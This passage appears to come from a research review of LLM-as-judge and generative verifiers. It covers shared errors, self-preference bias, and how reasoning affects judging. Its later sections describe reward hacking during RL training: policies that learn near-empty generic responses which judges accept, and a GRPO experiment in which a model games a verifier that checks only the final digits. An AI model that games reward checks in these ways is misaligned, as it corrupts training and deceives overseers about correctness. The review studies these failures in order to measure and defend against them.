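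Wrong answer keys could also make strong generators' errors look harder to catch than they are. If a benchmark lists the wrong answer to a problem, a strong generator's correct solution will be marked wrong, and a verifier that accepts it will be counted as mistaken. Keeping only problems that every generator failed at least once makes this worse, because it removes easy problems that a strong model solves every time but keeps those with wrong keys. The researchers used several programs and two language models to check whether answers marked wrong were equivalent to the key. This check can find correct answers in an unusual format, but it doesn't help when the key itself is wrong.

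Wrong keys are very unlikely to explain most of the fall, though. Suppose the verifier really rejects 68% of wrong answers from both generators, and accepts 95% of the correct answers that a bad key has marked wrong. If $m$ is the share of such answers among the strong generator's supposed errors, the measured true negative rate is

$$0.68(1-m) + 0.05m$$

$m$ would have to be 81% to bring this down to 0.17. Even 20% bad keys would leave most of the difference unexplained.

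### Errors that judge and generator share

A judge can also miss an error because it would have made the same one. The 68% and 17% figures may partly reflect this, since Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B both come from Alibaba, while Llama-3.1-8B comes from Meta.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how alike two models' mistakes are. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so the measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

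$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models choose the same option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would. (The full version uses the probabilities the models assign to each option.) On questions with ten options, two independent models that are each right 80% of the time would agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2/9$, or 64.4%, of the questions. If the two models agree on 75%, CAPA is 0.30. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, unlike a count of questions that both models get wrong.

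Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-form answers from 39 models without reference answers, and measured each model's similarity to the judge on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model scored 51%.

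They also grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions increased the similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to be the reason. The evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice questions, which have only a few possible wrong answers.

Lu and colleagues tested 21 models as verifiers and found that those better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers the more their own written solutions resembled those of the model they were judging, both within and across families.

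Neither pattern shows whether models are lenient towards their own errors, because some judges may accept nearly everything and some generators' errors may fool every judge. To test this, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six small open models judge their own and each other's wrong answers to questions about medical images, without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for both possibilities, each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own. A model that accepts half of the others' errors would then accept 70% to 90% of its own. Having the model answer the question again without seeing the first answer didn't help much, because in 79% of cases it gave the same wrong answer or a compatible one.

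*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) shows mathematically that shared errors also limit the benefit of repeated checks. For example, the strong generator above could be paired with a verifier that accepts 83% of its errors and, for simplicity, is assumed never to reject a correct answer. If each check has an independent 17% chance of catching each error, requiring five passes raises the share of correct answers among accepted answers from 80% to 91%, and requiring twenty raises it to 99%. But if the verifier always catches the same 17% of errors and never catches the rest, the share stays at 83% after the first check. Real verifiers fall between these two cases, and the errors that survive early checks are the most likely to survive later ones.

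Shared errors can't be the whole explanation, however. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) graded models' answers using another model's answers as the key. This overrated weaker models, because the grading model shared some of their wrong answers, and underrated stronger ones, because it marked some of their correct answers wrong. Zhou and colleagues' verifiers accepted correct answers more readily when a stronger generator wrote them. A judge that only compared answers with its own would have no reason to do this, so the written solution must influence the verifiers too.

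### Solving ability and judging ability

A verifier that solves the problem itself can get the wrong answer and then reject a correct one. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. After Alice's move, Bob has six balls, and two of them are the colour she gave him, so the chance that the bags end up with the same contents is 1/3. A small generator got this right, but GPT-4o, as the verifier, calculated 1/5 and rejected the solution.

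This helps explain why difficulty mainly affects whether verifiers accept correct answers. True positive rates fell steadily as problems got harder. GPT-4.1-mini classified 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections on hard problems as containing a mistake in GPT-4o's own attempt at a solution.

A verifier that solves the question itself and accepts only matching answers can do worse than chance. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one, so it rejects every correct answer. A generator's wrong answer matches the verifier's about half the time, so the verifier rejects only about half of the wrong answers. The average of its true positive and true negative rates is then about 25%, compared with 50% for coin-flipping. Zhou and colleagues found averages below 50% on the hardest reasoning questions and suggest this mechanism as the cause.

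Across all problems, models that solved more were also better verifiers, but how much solving ability helped depended on difficulty:

- On problems of medium difficulty, which the models solved 40% to 50% of the time on average, verification improved steadily with solving ability.
- On hard problems, it levelled off. In one group of hard maths problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both averaged about 70% as verifiers.
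- On the easiest maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, yet their verification scores differed by about 10 points.

The kind of task also matters. Lu and colleagues found the largest verifier gains on Sudoku, logic puzzles and maths. Checking a completed Sudoku takes much less work than filling one in. The gains were smaller for factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

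### How checking can be easier than solving

Results on very hard maths seem more encouraging. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions to 80 recent olympiad-level problems, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematically trained annotators spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps, and found 1,080 correct and 780 wrong. Each model then judged the steps of its own solutions. On nearly every problem, a model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly.

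But a model can do this and still miss most errors. If a share $s$ of the steps is correct, the share that a judge gets right is

$$s \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-s) \cdot \text{TNR}$$

A judge that accepts every step without reading it scores exactly $s$, the same as the solver. It beats the solver as soon as it rejects more wrong steps than correct ones. Over the full set of solutions, 58% of the steps were correct, and the judges compare as follows:

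| Judge | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Steps judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 88% |

The last column follows from the other two. GPT-4.1 beats the 58% even though it misses six out of seven wrong steps. In the filtering example, where the strong generator was right 80% of the time, the verifier judged only 75% of that generator's answers correctly. Verification can look easier than solving when problems are hard and harder when they are easy, largely because the share of correct answers differs.

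The grading rule also makes wrong steps easier to reject. Any step that depends on an earlier mistake counts as wrong, so a judge that finds the first mistake can reject several later steps without finding another. When asked to name the first wrong step in a flawed solution, GPT-5 succeeded 62.7% of the time.

The two studies also vary different things. Pandit and colleagues compare a model's judging with its own solving, and both can improve together. Zhou and colleagues keep the verifier the same and change the generator. So a model can be better at checking than at solving and still catch fewer errors when the answers come from a stronger generator.

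Pandit and colleagues' results partly support Zhou and colleagues' main finding. All three judges caught errors most easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest generator, which produced only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72. But the hardest errors to catch came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, not from GPT-5, which produced more fully correct solutions. With only three generators, each failing on a different set of problems, these results provide little evidence about whether the trend continues among the strongest models.

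### Models from 2026

The largest open generator in Zhou and colleagues' main experiment has 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o is several generations old. Nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison with 2026 frontier models as both generators and verifiers, though newer studies test parts of the argument.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open models. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using judges from different providers didn't help, and adjusting for the difficulty of the pairs left the correlation among frontier judges almost unchanged. *Nine Judges,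 Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that a panel of nine judges from seven model families carries about as much information as two independent votes.

Wrong labels could explain much of the correlation between the frontier judges' errors. When a label is wrong, good judges all disagree with it, and this counts as a shared error. If 4% of the labels were wrong and the judges otherwise erred independently, judges with a measured accuracy of 92% would have an error correlation of about 0.43. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation among their open judges. But those judges were wrong more than a third of the time, so bad labels would account for few of their errors.

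*The Future of Facts* (2026) tested whether GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 reject false claims about which song held a given place in the US singles chart in a given week. Both models rejected a song less often if it had held that place in a nearby week than if it was a random song from the top ten, and the difference was largest for songs that were one week off. So errors close to the truth are still harder for these models to catch. If stronger generators' errors are more often near misses, they would be harder to catch for this reason too, but the experiment doesn't test that.

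*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. It tests how well judges recognise wrong answers that passed an automatic reward check, and compares a 1.5-billion-parameter generator with models from frontier labs. The paper declines to attribute the difference between the two levels to capability, because the answer sets and experimental stages also differed. Its generators were also below the top tier of mid-2026, and it warns against assuming that errors from the best models are either harder or easier to recognise.

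## How generative verifiers check an answer and what the reasoning gains

A judge that writes out a check before giving its verdict can redo the calculation instead of relying on its overall impression of an answer. Zhang and colleagues show the difference with a grade-school problem in which two services normally cost $10 each but are 20% off when bundled. The proposed solution overlooks the word "each" and prices the pair at $8. A scalar reward model gave this solution a 0.999 probability of being correct. A generative verifier wrote that the pair should cost $20 × 0.8 = $16, and scored the solution 0.0015.

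### From a verdict token to a written check

In the simplest version of the method, the verifier sees a problem $x$, a solution $y$ and the question $I$, "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". Training teaches it to continue with "Yes" after correct solutions and "No" after wrong ones, in the same way that language models learn to predict any other text. The score is the probability it gives to "Yes":

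$$r_{\text{direct}}(x, y) = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I)$$

Zhang and colleagues also trained the verifier to write correct solutions itself, by minimising

$$L = L_{\text{verify}} + \lambda L_{\text{solve}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the solving examples count. This improved verification on every task, though too many solving examples made it worse.

In the full version, the verifier first writes a critique $v$ that goes through the solution step by step, and only then answers the question. A critique can itself contain a mistake, so the researchers sampled $K$ critiques, usually 32, and averaged the scores:

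$$r(x, y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v_i, I)$$

Training this version requires example critiques. For grade-school maths, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote them with access to a correct solution, which the verifier never saw. The researchers kept the critiques that reached the right verdict. If Gemini had not seen the solution, many poor critiques would have passed this filter, because a guess at a yes-or-no verdict is right half the time.

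These were strong results in 2024. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model as the verifier, best-of-n raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's accuracy on GSM8K from 73% to 93.4%. The same verifier, trained only on grade-school problems, raised accuracy on competition problems from 28% to 44.6%. But most of such a gain can come from selection itself, which a scalar reward model also provides. The researchers compared the two on maths questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark:

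| Questions | One answer | Scalar reward model selects | Generative verifier selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High school | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

The generative verifier added 0.5 to 3.5 points, with larger gains on the harder subjects. The critique probably accounts for most of this, since the version without one did about as well as the scalar reward model or slightly better. Training also mattered, since the small fine-tuned verifiers beat Gemini 1.0 Pro, a more capable model that wrote just as many critiques but had no special training.

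Later judges mostly learn to reason through reinforcement learning instead of by imitating example critiques. *Critique to Verify* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined the two methods, training a verifier first on synthetic critiques and then with reinforcement learning. The verifier averages the scores from several critiques of each solution and uses them to weight a vote among the solutions. This weighted vote beat a plain majority vote. Many general-purpose models now have a reasoning mode, so a developer can get a written check without training a verifier.

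### How a written check can help or fail

A quick judge's internal activations may contain information that its verdict doesn't reflect. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 open models on LLMBar pairs in which the worse answer looks better. The models' verdicts matched the human labels 45.6% of the time. A small classifier trained on the same models' activations matched them 84.6% of the time, and 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features. Writing out a check might bring some of this information into the verdict, but the researchers didn't test that.

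When writing a critique, a verifier can also adopt the answer's framing, as in Zhou and colleagues' prime-number example, where the verifier repeated the generator's false claim. It can also rely on its own wrong solution and reject a correct answer.

There is weaker evidence that judges settle on a verdict first and then write a critique to justify it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that this happens in models that answer questions. The researchers could predict a model's final answer from its activations before it began to reason. Pushing the activations towards another answer often changed the model's conclusion, and its reasoning then sometimes contained invented facts or a conclusion that didn't follow. Judges could well do the same, but the experiments didn't include them.

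In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) told GPT-4o that one of two answers dated from 2025 and the other from 1950. It chose the first answer 72% of the time when that answer was labelled 2025, and 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. None of its justifications mentioned the dates. However, GPT-4o gave its verdict before its justification, so the justification couldn't have affected the choice. The result shows that a developer can't rely on a judge's explanation to reveal a bias. It doesn't show that a judge that writes its check first has already settled on a verdict before reasoning.

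Judges also reach correct verdicts for bad reasons. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), models often picked the better of two answers but wrote a flawed critique. They rarely reached the right answer to a maths problem through invalid reasoning, because maths problems have far more possible wrong answers. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) finds that when judges are trained only to reach the right verdict, their reasons diverge from the ones people give. Rewarding the reasons as well raised agreement with people's reasons from 25% to 37%, which is still low.

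On the other hand, the content of an analysis can clearly change a verdict. Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, had GPT-4o choose between a correct answer given as a bare number and a wrong answer with a full worked solution. It chose correctly 71.6% of the time. A second model then looked for bias in its verdict. When GPT-4o saw only whether this model had found bias, its accuracy rose to 76.4%, and when it also saw the written analysis, to 91.2%. (The analysis compared the two answers, so it may have done some of the maths for GPT-4o.)

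### Reasoning switched on and off

The cleanest way to measure what reasoning adds is to use the same model with and without it. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, did this with three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, showing each pair of answers in both orders. These are the results for the largest, with 4 billion parameters, averaged over the benchmark's four categories:

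| Method | Accuracy | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Quick verdict | 79.1% | 1.0× |
| Several quick verdicts combined | 80.0% | 3.0× |
| Seven labelled examples in the prompt | 83.6% | 8.2× |
| A rubric | 84.0% | 1.3× |
| A reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 1.4× |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 89.7% | 1.8× |

Reasoning helped most on pairs that required working something out. Accuracy rose from 77% to 96% on maths and coding pairs and from 60% to 79% on difficult chat pairs, but only from 84% to 88% on safety, where a rubric reached 95%. On the difficult chat pairs, reasoning corrected 22.5% of the verdicts but turned 4.0% from right to wrong. The two smaller models also gained about 10 points on average, but almost nothing on safety, and the smallest remained below 50% on safety and difficult chat.

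Jayarao and colleagues also measured how often the 4-billion-parameter model kept its verdict after a change that shouldn't matter:

| Change | Quick verdict | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the order of the answers | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Claiming that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Naming an author, such as ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Giving an author's demographic identity | 87.8% | 93.2% |
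| Adding an irrelevant sentence | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Lengthening the worse answer | 73.9% | 83.5% |

Some of this improvement probably reflects more consistent verdicts in general, not resistance to a particular bias. Adding an irrelevant sentence gives a rough baseline, and reasoning raised consistency by 4.6 points there too. The length test covered only two categories, difficult chat and maths and coding. On those categories, reasoning raised consistency by 9.6 points after lengthening and by 8.6 points after an irrelevant sentence, so there is little sign that it protects against length in particular. Even with reasoning, lengthening the worse answer changed 28% of the verdicts on difficult chat pairs.

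Results for larger models are more mixed. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length, and R1-70B with Llama 3.3-70B, the model it was built from. They attached a false claim of majority support to the worse of two answers, or a false expert endorsement to a wrong option in a ten-option factual question. These are the average falls in accuracy over four datasets, in percentage points:

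| False claim | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.3-70B | R1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority support, preference pairs | 33 | 21 | 37 | 28 |
| Expert endorsement, factual questions | 22 | 11 | 14 | 20 |

The researchers conclude that reasoning models are no more robust to claims of majority support, but in their figures both reasoning models lost less accuracy than their non-reasoning counterparts. GPT-4o, which has no reasoning mode, lost only 7 points, so the choice of model seems to matter more than reasoning. Expert endorsements reduced R1-70B's accuracy more than Llama's on three of the four factual datasets. On history questions, R1-70B fell from 61% to 29%, and Llama from 69% to 52%. These measurements are noisy, since R1-70B's accuracy on the maths questions before any false claim ranged from 37% to 57% across the paper's tests.

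The same study found that text that merely looks like reasoning can sway judges. Putting "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between two answers made the DeepSeek judges favour the later one more. DeepSeek-V3 did this too, so the effect doesn't require a long reasoning process. Lu and colleagues found that models gain less from checking their own answers after they are trained to reason.

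Short explanations can make scores less accurate. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had judges score answers from 1 to 9 and took the average score, weighted by the probability the judge gave each score. Judges that gave no explanation were more accurate in 30 of 40 comparisons. On RewardBench, with answers scored one at a time, Llama-3.1-8B got 79.3% without an explanation and 72.7% with one, while GPT-4o got 88.0% and 87.4%. This is probably because a judge that has written an explanation puts nearly all the probability on one score, which hides slight preferences and uncertainty. When the judges only had to name the better answer, explanations usually helped the smaller models.

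*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes the same problem with verdicts. A judge commits itself in the explanation before it writes the verdict, so the verdict's probability is a poor measure of the judge's doubts. Zhang and colleagues' averaging therefore matters more, because disagreement between separate critiques can still show that the verifier is unsure.

### More checks for each answer

Averaging a verifier's critiques reduces noise, but it also makes a consistent mistake more likely to decide the result. Suppose a verifier accepts a correct answer in 80% of its critiques and a wrong one in 60%. If ties are broken at random, the wrong answer wins 40% of the time with one critique per answer and about 4% of the time with 32. If the wrong answer is more persuasive and the two acceptance rates are reversed, going from one critique to 32 raises its chance of winning from 60% to about 96%.

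*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) separates ranking errors into variance and bias. Extra compute can also be used to ask the verifier a better question. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) finds that finer scores, repeated evaluation and separate criteria all improve a verifier, and that better verification improves best-of-n on long tasks.

In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) tested how much checking alone can achieve. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 answers to each question and checked each answer up to 50 times. In each check, it rewrote the answer as a theorem with lemmas and proofs and looked for errors. If the three highest-scoring answers disagreed but scored within 5% of each other, it compared them in pairs, 100 times per pair, looking for where they diverged.

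| Benchmark | One answer | Most common of 200 | Checked, no comparison | Checked and compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15 questions) | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 457 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 125 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 94 | 97 |

On MATH, checking each answer separately did slightly worse than taking the most common answer. The top three answers had an average score of nearly 90%, so the scores hardly separated them, and the improvement came from comparing the answers with each other. Comparison helps because it points the judge to where an error may be, and models often miss an error until they are shown where it is.

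Rewriting the answer also cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 12% to 7% and the share of correct answers rejected from 11% to 7%, on 120 answers to six AIME questions. The verifier had therefore become better at telling right from wrong, not just stricter. Checking pieces of an answer in separate conversations raised both error rates.

The full procedure would cost about $650 per question, or $200 if weak answers are dropped early. Using the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash for the checks reduces the cost to $12, but accuracy improves less.

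Zhao and colleagues also built a test from difficult cases left over from these experiments. Other models judged one answer at a time, or a correct and a wrong answer side by side. The arrows show the change from a single verdict to a majority of five:

| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Right choice side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.5% → 77.4% | 31.0% → 30.0% | 43.2% → 35.4% |
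| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% → 90.3% | 22.5% → 17.5% | 56.1% → 61.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.5% → 77.4% | 44.5% → 42.5% | 58.0% → 58.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 75.4% → 77.4% | 56.5% → 55.0% | 80.0% → 89.1% |
| o1-preview | 100% → 100% | 68.8% → 79.4% | 84.5% → 92.0% |

The last two models reason at length, and they caught more of the wrong answers. The two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted about the same share of correct answers, so the 12-point gain in rejecting wrong ones doesn't come only from being stricter. Voting helped o1-preview, which was usually right, and hurt GPT-4o's side-by-side choices, which were usually wrong, roughly as expected from the arithmetic. The percentages suggest that the test has only a few dozen problems, so the smaller differences mean little.

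### When a larger pool helps the verifier

Zhao and colleagues found that a verifier's accuracy rose with the number of sampled answers it had to choose from, even though a larger pool gives it more chances to pick a wrong one. They tested this on questions where at least one sampled answer was correct. They attribute the gain to some correct answers being easier to verify than others. An answer may be right but skip a step, and a larger pool is more likely to include a correct one that justifies every step.

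On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 answers gave the same wrong result, with an average score of 0.36. The highest-scoring wrong result got 0.76. Only one answer was correct, and it scored 0.98.

Whether this outweighs the growth in persuasive errors depends on which kind of answer gets the very highest scores. In the earlier best-of-n example, 30% of answers were correct and 2% were persuasive errors that outscored all of them. Now suppose that one in thirty of the correct answers, or 1% of all answers, is clear enough to outscore the persuasive errors. Writing $a$ for this share, and $c$ and $w$ as before for the shares of correct answers and persuasive errors,

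$$\text{accuracy}(n) = 1 - (1-a)^n + (1-a-w)^n - (1-w-c)^n$$

| $n$ | No correct answer outscores the persuasive errors | One in thirty does |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80.5% | 81.5% |
| 32 | 52.4% | 65.2% |
| 100 | 13.3% | 68.2% |
| 500 | 0.0% | 99.3% |

In the second case, accuracy still dips to about 61% near $n = 54$ before recovering, because persuasive errors are twice as common as the clearest correct answers and tend to appear first. If the generator also wrote an even more persuasive error once in 10,000 answers, accuracy would eventually fall again. Yano and colleagues describe this competition between the highest correct and highest wrong scores. A steady rise up to 200 answers doesn't show whether accuracy will fall later.

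A better verifier could have raised accuracy much further. On LiveBench's spatial puzzles, the pool contained a correct answer 95.6% of the time, but the full procedure chose one only 46.7% of the time. All of these results come from a generator that wasn't trained against the verifier, so its errors were no more persuasive than usual.

### What a fixed test set can measure

A fixed test set can show that a judge has a weakness. If lengthening an answer changes 28% of a judge's verdicts, a search for high scores can exploit this. A good result is much weaker evidence that no such weakness exists. If a judge rejects all 1,000 wrong answers in a test, its false positive rate could still be 0.3%, since a judge with that rate would pass the test 5% of the time. At that rate, it would have a 95% chance of accepting at least one of the next 1,000 wrong answers. One such answer can be enough to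 make best-of-n select a wrong answer, and training can make such answers common.

That calculation also holds only if the new wrong answers resemble the ones in the test. A different generator, or the same one after more training, may make other kinds of errors, so Iyengar recommends remeasuring a verifier's error rates whenever the generator changes. Tests of individual biases are similarly limited because they cover only the features researchers thought to vary.

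Accuracy on standard test sets is also becoming less informative. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, agreement with people's reasons clearly separated GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro from the other judges, while accuracy did not. Zhao and colleagues' leftover cases are a harder test because they come from a search that had already gone through hundreds of answers per question. But Gemini 1.5 Pro checked the answers in that search, so the cases reflect its weaknesses, and finding another judge's weaknesses would require running the search with that judge as the checker.

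## What models learn when a generative verifier supplies the reward

A judge's mistakes change the generator in reinforcement learning, but not in best-of-n sampling, because the training algorithm makes every accepted answer, right or wrong, more likely in the next round. The generator then produces more errors of the kind the judge accepts, and the judge rewards them again.

A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of answers to each question, often eight, and the judge gives each one a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then computes each answer's advantage,

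$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If the reward is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones, and the judge accepts a share $s$ of the group, each accepted answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-s)/s}$. That is 2.6 when the judge accepts one answer in eight and 0.38 when it accepts seven. A lone accepted error on a hard question therefore pushes the policy seven times as strongly as one accepted answer on a question where nearly everything passes.

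As a simplified example, suppose each round of training doubles the odds of every accepted answer relative to the rejected ones:

| | Correct | Accepted errors | Rejected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier question, at the start | 30% | 2% | 68% |
| Easier question, after 10 rounds | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| Hard question, at the start | 0.1% | 1% | 98.9% |
| Hard question, after 10 rounds | 8% | 84% | 8% |

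Training here removes only the rejected answers, so the ratio of correct answers to accepted errors stays the same, and the policy's final accuracy is about equal to the judge's initial precision. Real training can do worse, because a policy has to work out each correct answer separately, while a trick that fools the judge on one question may work on all of them.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

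Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this happens. They treat training as continuous gradient ascent on the rewards of a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. If $s$ is the share of answers it accepts and $h$ is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, the policy is correct $s(1-h)$ of the time. The rate of change of correctness is

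$$(1-h)\frac{ds}{dt} - s\frac{dh}{dt}$$

so correctness falls whenever the second term is larger than the first. If acceptance rises from 60% to 80% while $h$ rises from 30% to 50%, the reward curve looks excellent, but correctness has slipped from 42% to 40%.

Whether $h$ grows depends on how the three kinds of answer are connected inside the model. Let $g_C$, $g_E$ and $g_R$ be the average directions in which to move the model's parameters to make correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers more likely. Then $h$ grows exactly when

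$$(g_E - g_C)\cdot(g_C - g_R) + h\,\lVert g_E - g_C\rVert^2 > 0$$

The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. Learning to write tidy, complete solutions might have this effect if it turns failed attempts into accepted errors faster than into correct answers. The second term is never negative and grows with $h$, so accepted errors that are already common tend to become more common. But the first term can be negative and outweigh the second, and then training with a flawed verifier lowers the share of errors.

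The researchers also trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the beginning wrong. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. These figures show how far the process can go, which may not be typical, because the researchers built the task to make cheating easy and the model had seen examples of it beforehand.

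### Near-empty answers that pass a reference-based check

A policy can learn to exploit a judge even when the judge has the correct answer and mainly has to compare it with the policy's. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed this way. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, saw the question, the reference answer and the policy's response. During the run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing only generic phrases of the sort that introduce a solution, which the judge kept accepting as correct.

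The researchers then tested ten near-empty responses on a range of judges. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were generic openings or headings, some in other languages. None contained an answer, so a judge should reject them every time. The table gives the share that each judge accepted, averaged over the ten responses, on two general sets of questions and three sets of maths problems:

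| Judge | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Worst single case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-70B | 66.2% | 76.6% | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 62.3% | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 20.2% | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 2.6% | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% | 37.3% |

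Claude 4 Sonnet and o1 rejected nearly all of these responses on several of the sets, but each had a weak spot. Claude accepted more than a quarter on MATH and AIME, and o1 accepted 17.6% on GSM8K, the easiest of the maths sets. For training, the last column matters more than the averages, since a policy needs only one response that works. (All of these judges are now several generations old.)

Larger judges weren't reliably harder to fool. Among Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest near-empty responses, but its verdicts on ordinary answers agreed with people's only slightly more often than chance. Acceptance rose sharply at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

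Reasoning did not fix the problem either. The researchers had two judges reason step by step and took a majority vote over five verdicts. Averaged over the five sets, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. On GSM8K, the smaller model's rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. Reasoning and voting changed together, so the test doesn't separate their effects, but voting alone is unlikely to make a usually correct judge wrong most of the time.

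Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt helped much more. Qwen2.5-72B then accepted none of the near-empty responses on GSM8K and 2.8% on MATH. This is probably because a judge given the question starts solving it, reaches the reference answer, and then marks the response correct without checking whether it contains that answer. That would also explain why reasoning made things worse on easy maths. The change did little on NaturalReasoning, where acceptance fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and a judge needs the question to assess many open-ended answers.

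Retraining the judge worked best. The researchers took 160,000 labelled verdicts from earlier work and added 20,000 examples, made by cutting a model's solutions down to their first sentence and labelling them wrong. A Qwen2.5-7B judge trained on this mixture accepted 0.1% of the near-empty responses on average and 2.9% in the worst case, and it agreed with people on ordinary answers as well as GPT-4o did. Without the added examples, the same model accepted 1.1% on average and 11.5% in the worst case. Most of the resistance came from ordinary training as a verifier, and the added examples removed most of the remaining weakness.

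### More accurate verifiers that are easier to exploit

Training as a verifier can also have the opposite effect. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, started with the kind of program that usually checks maths answers in training. The answers it accepts are almost certainly correct, but it also rejects about 14% of correct answers, often because of an unusual format. The researchers therefore had a small language model recheck the answers the program rejected, and used the combined verdict to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

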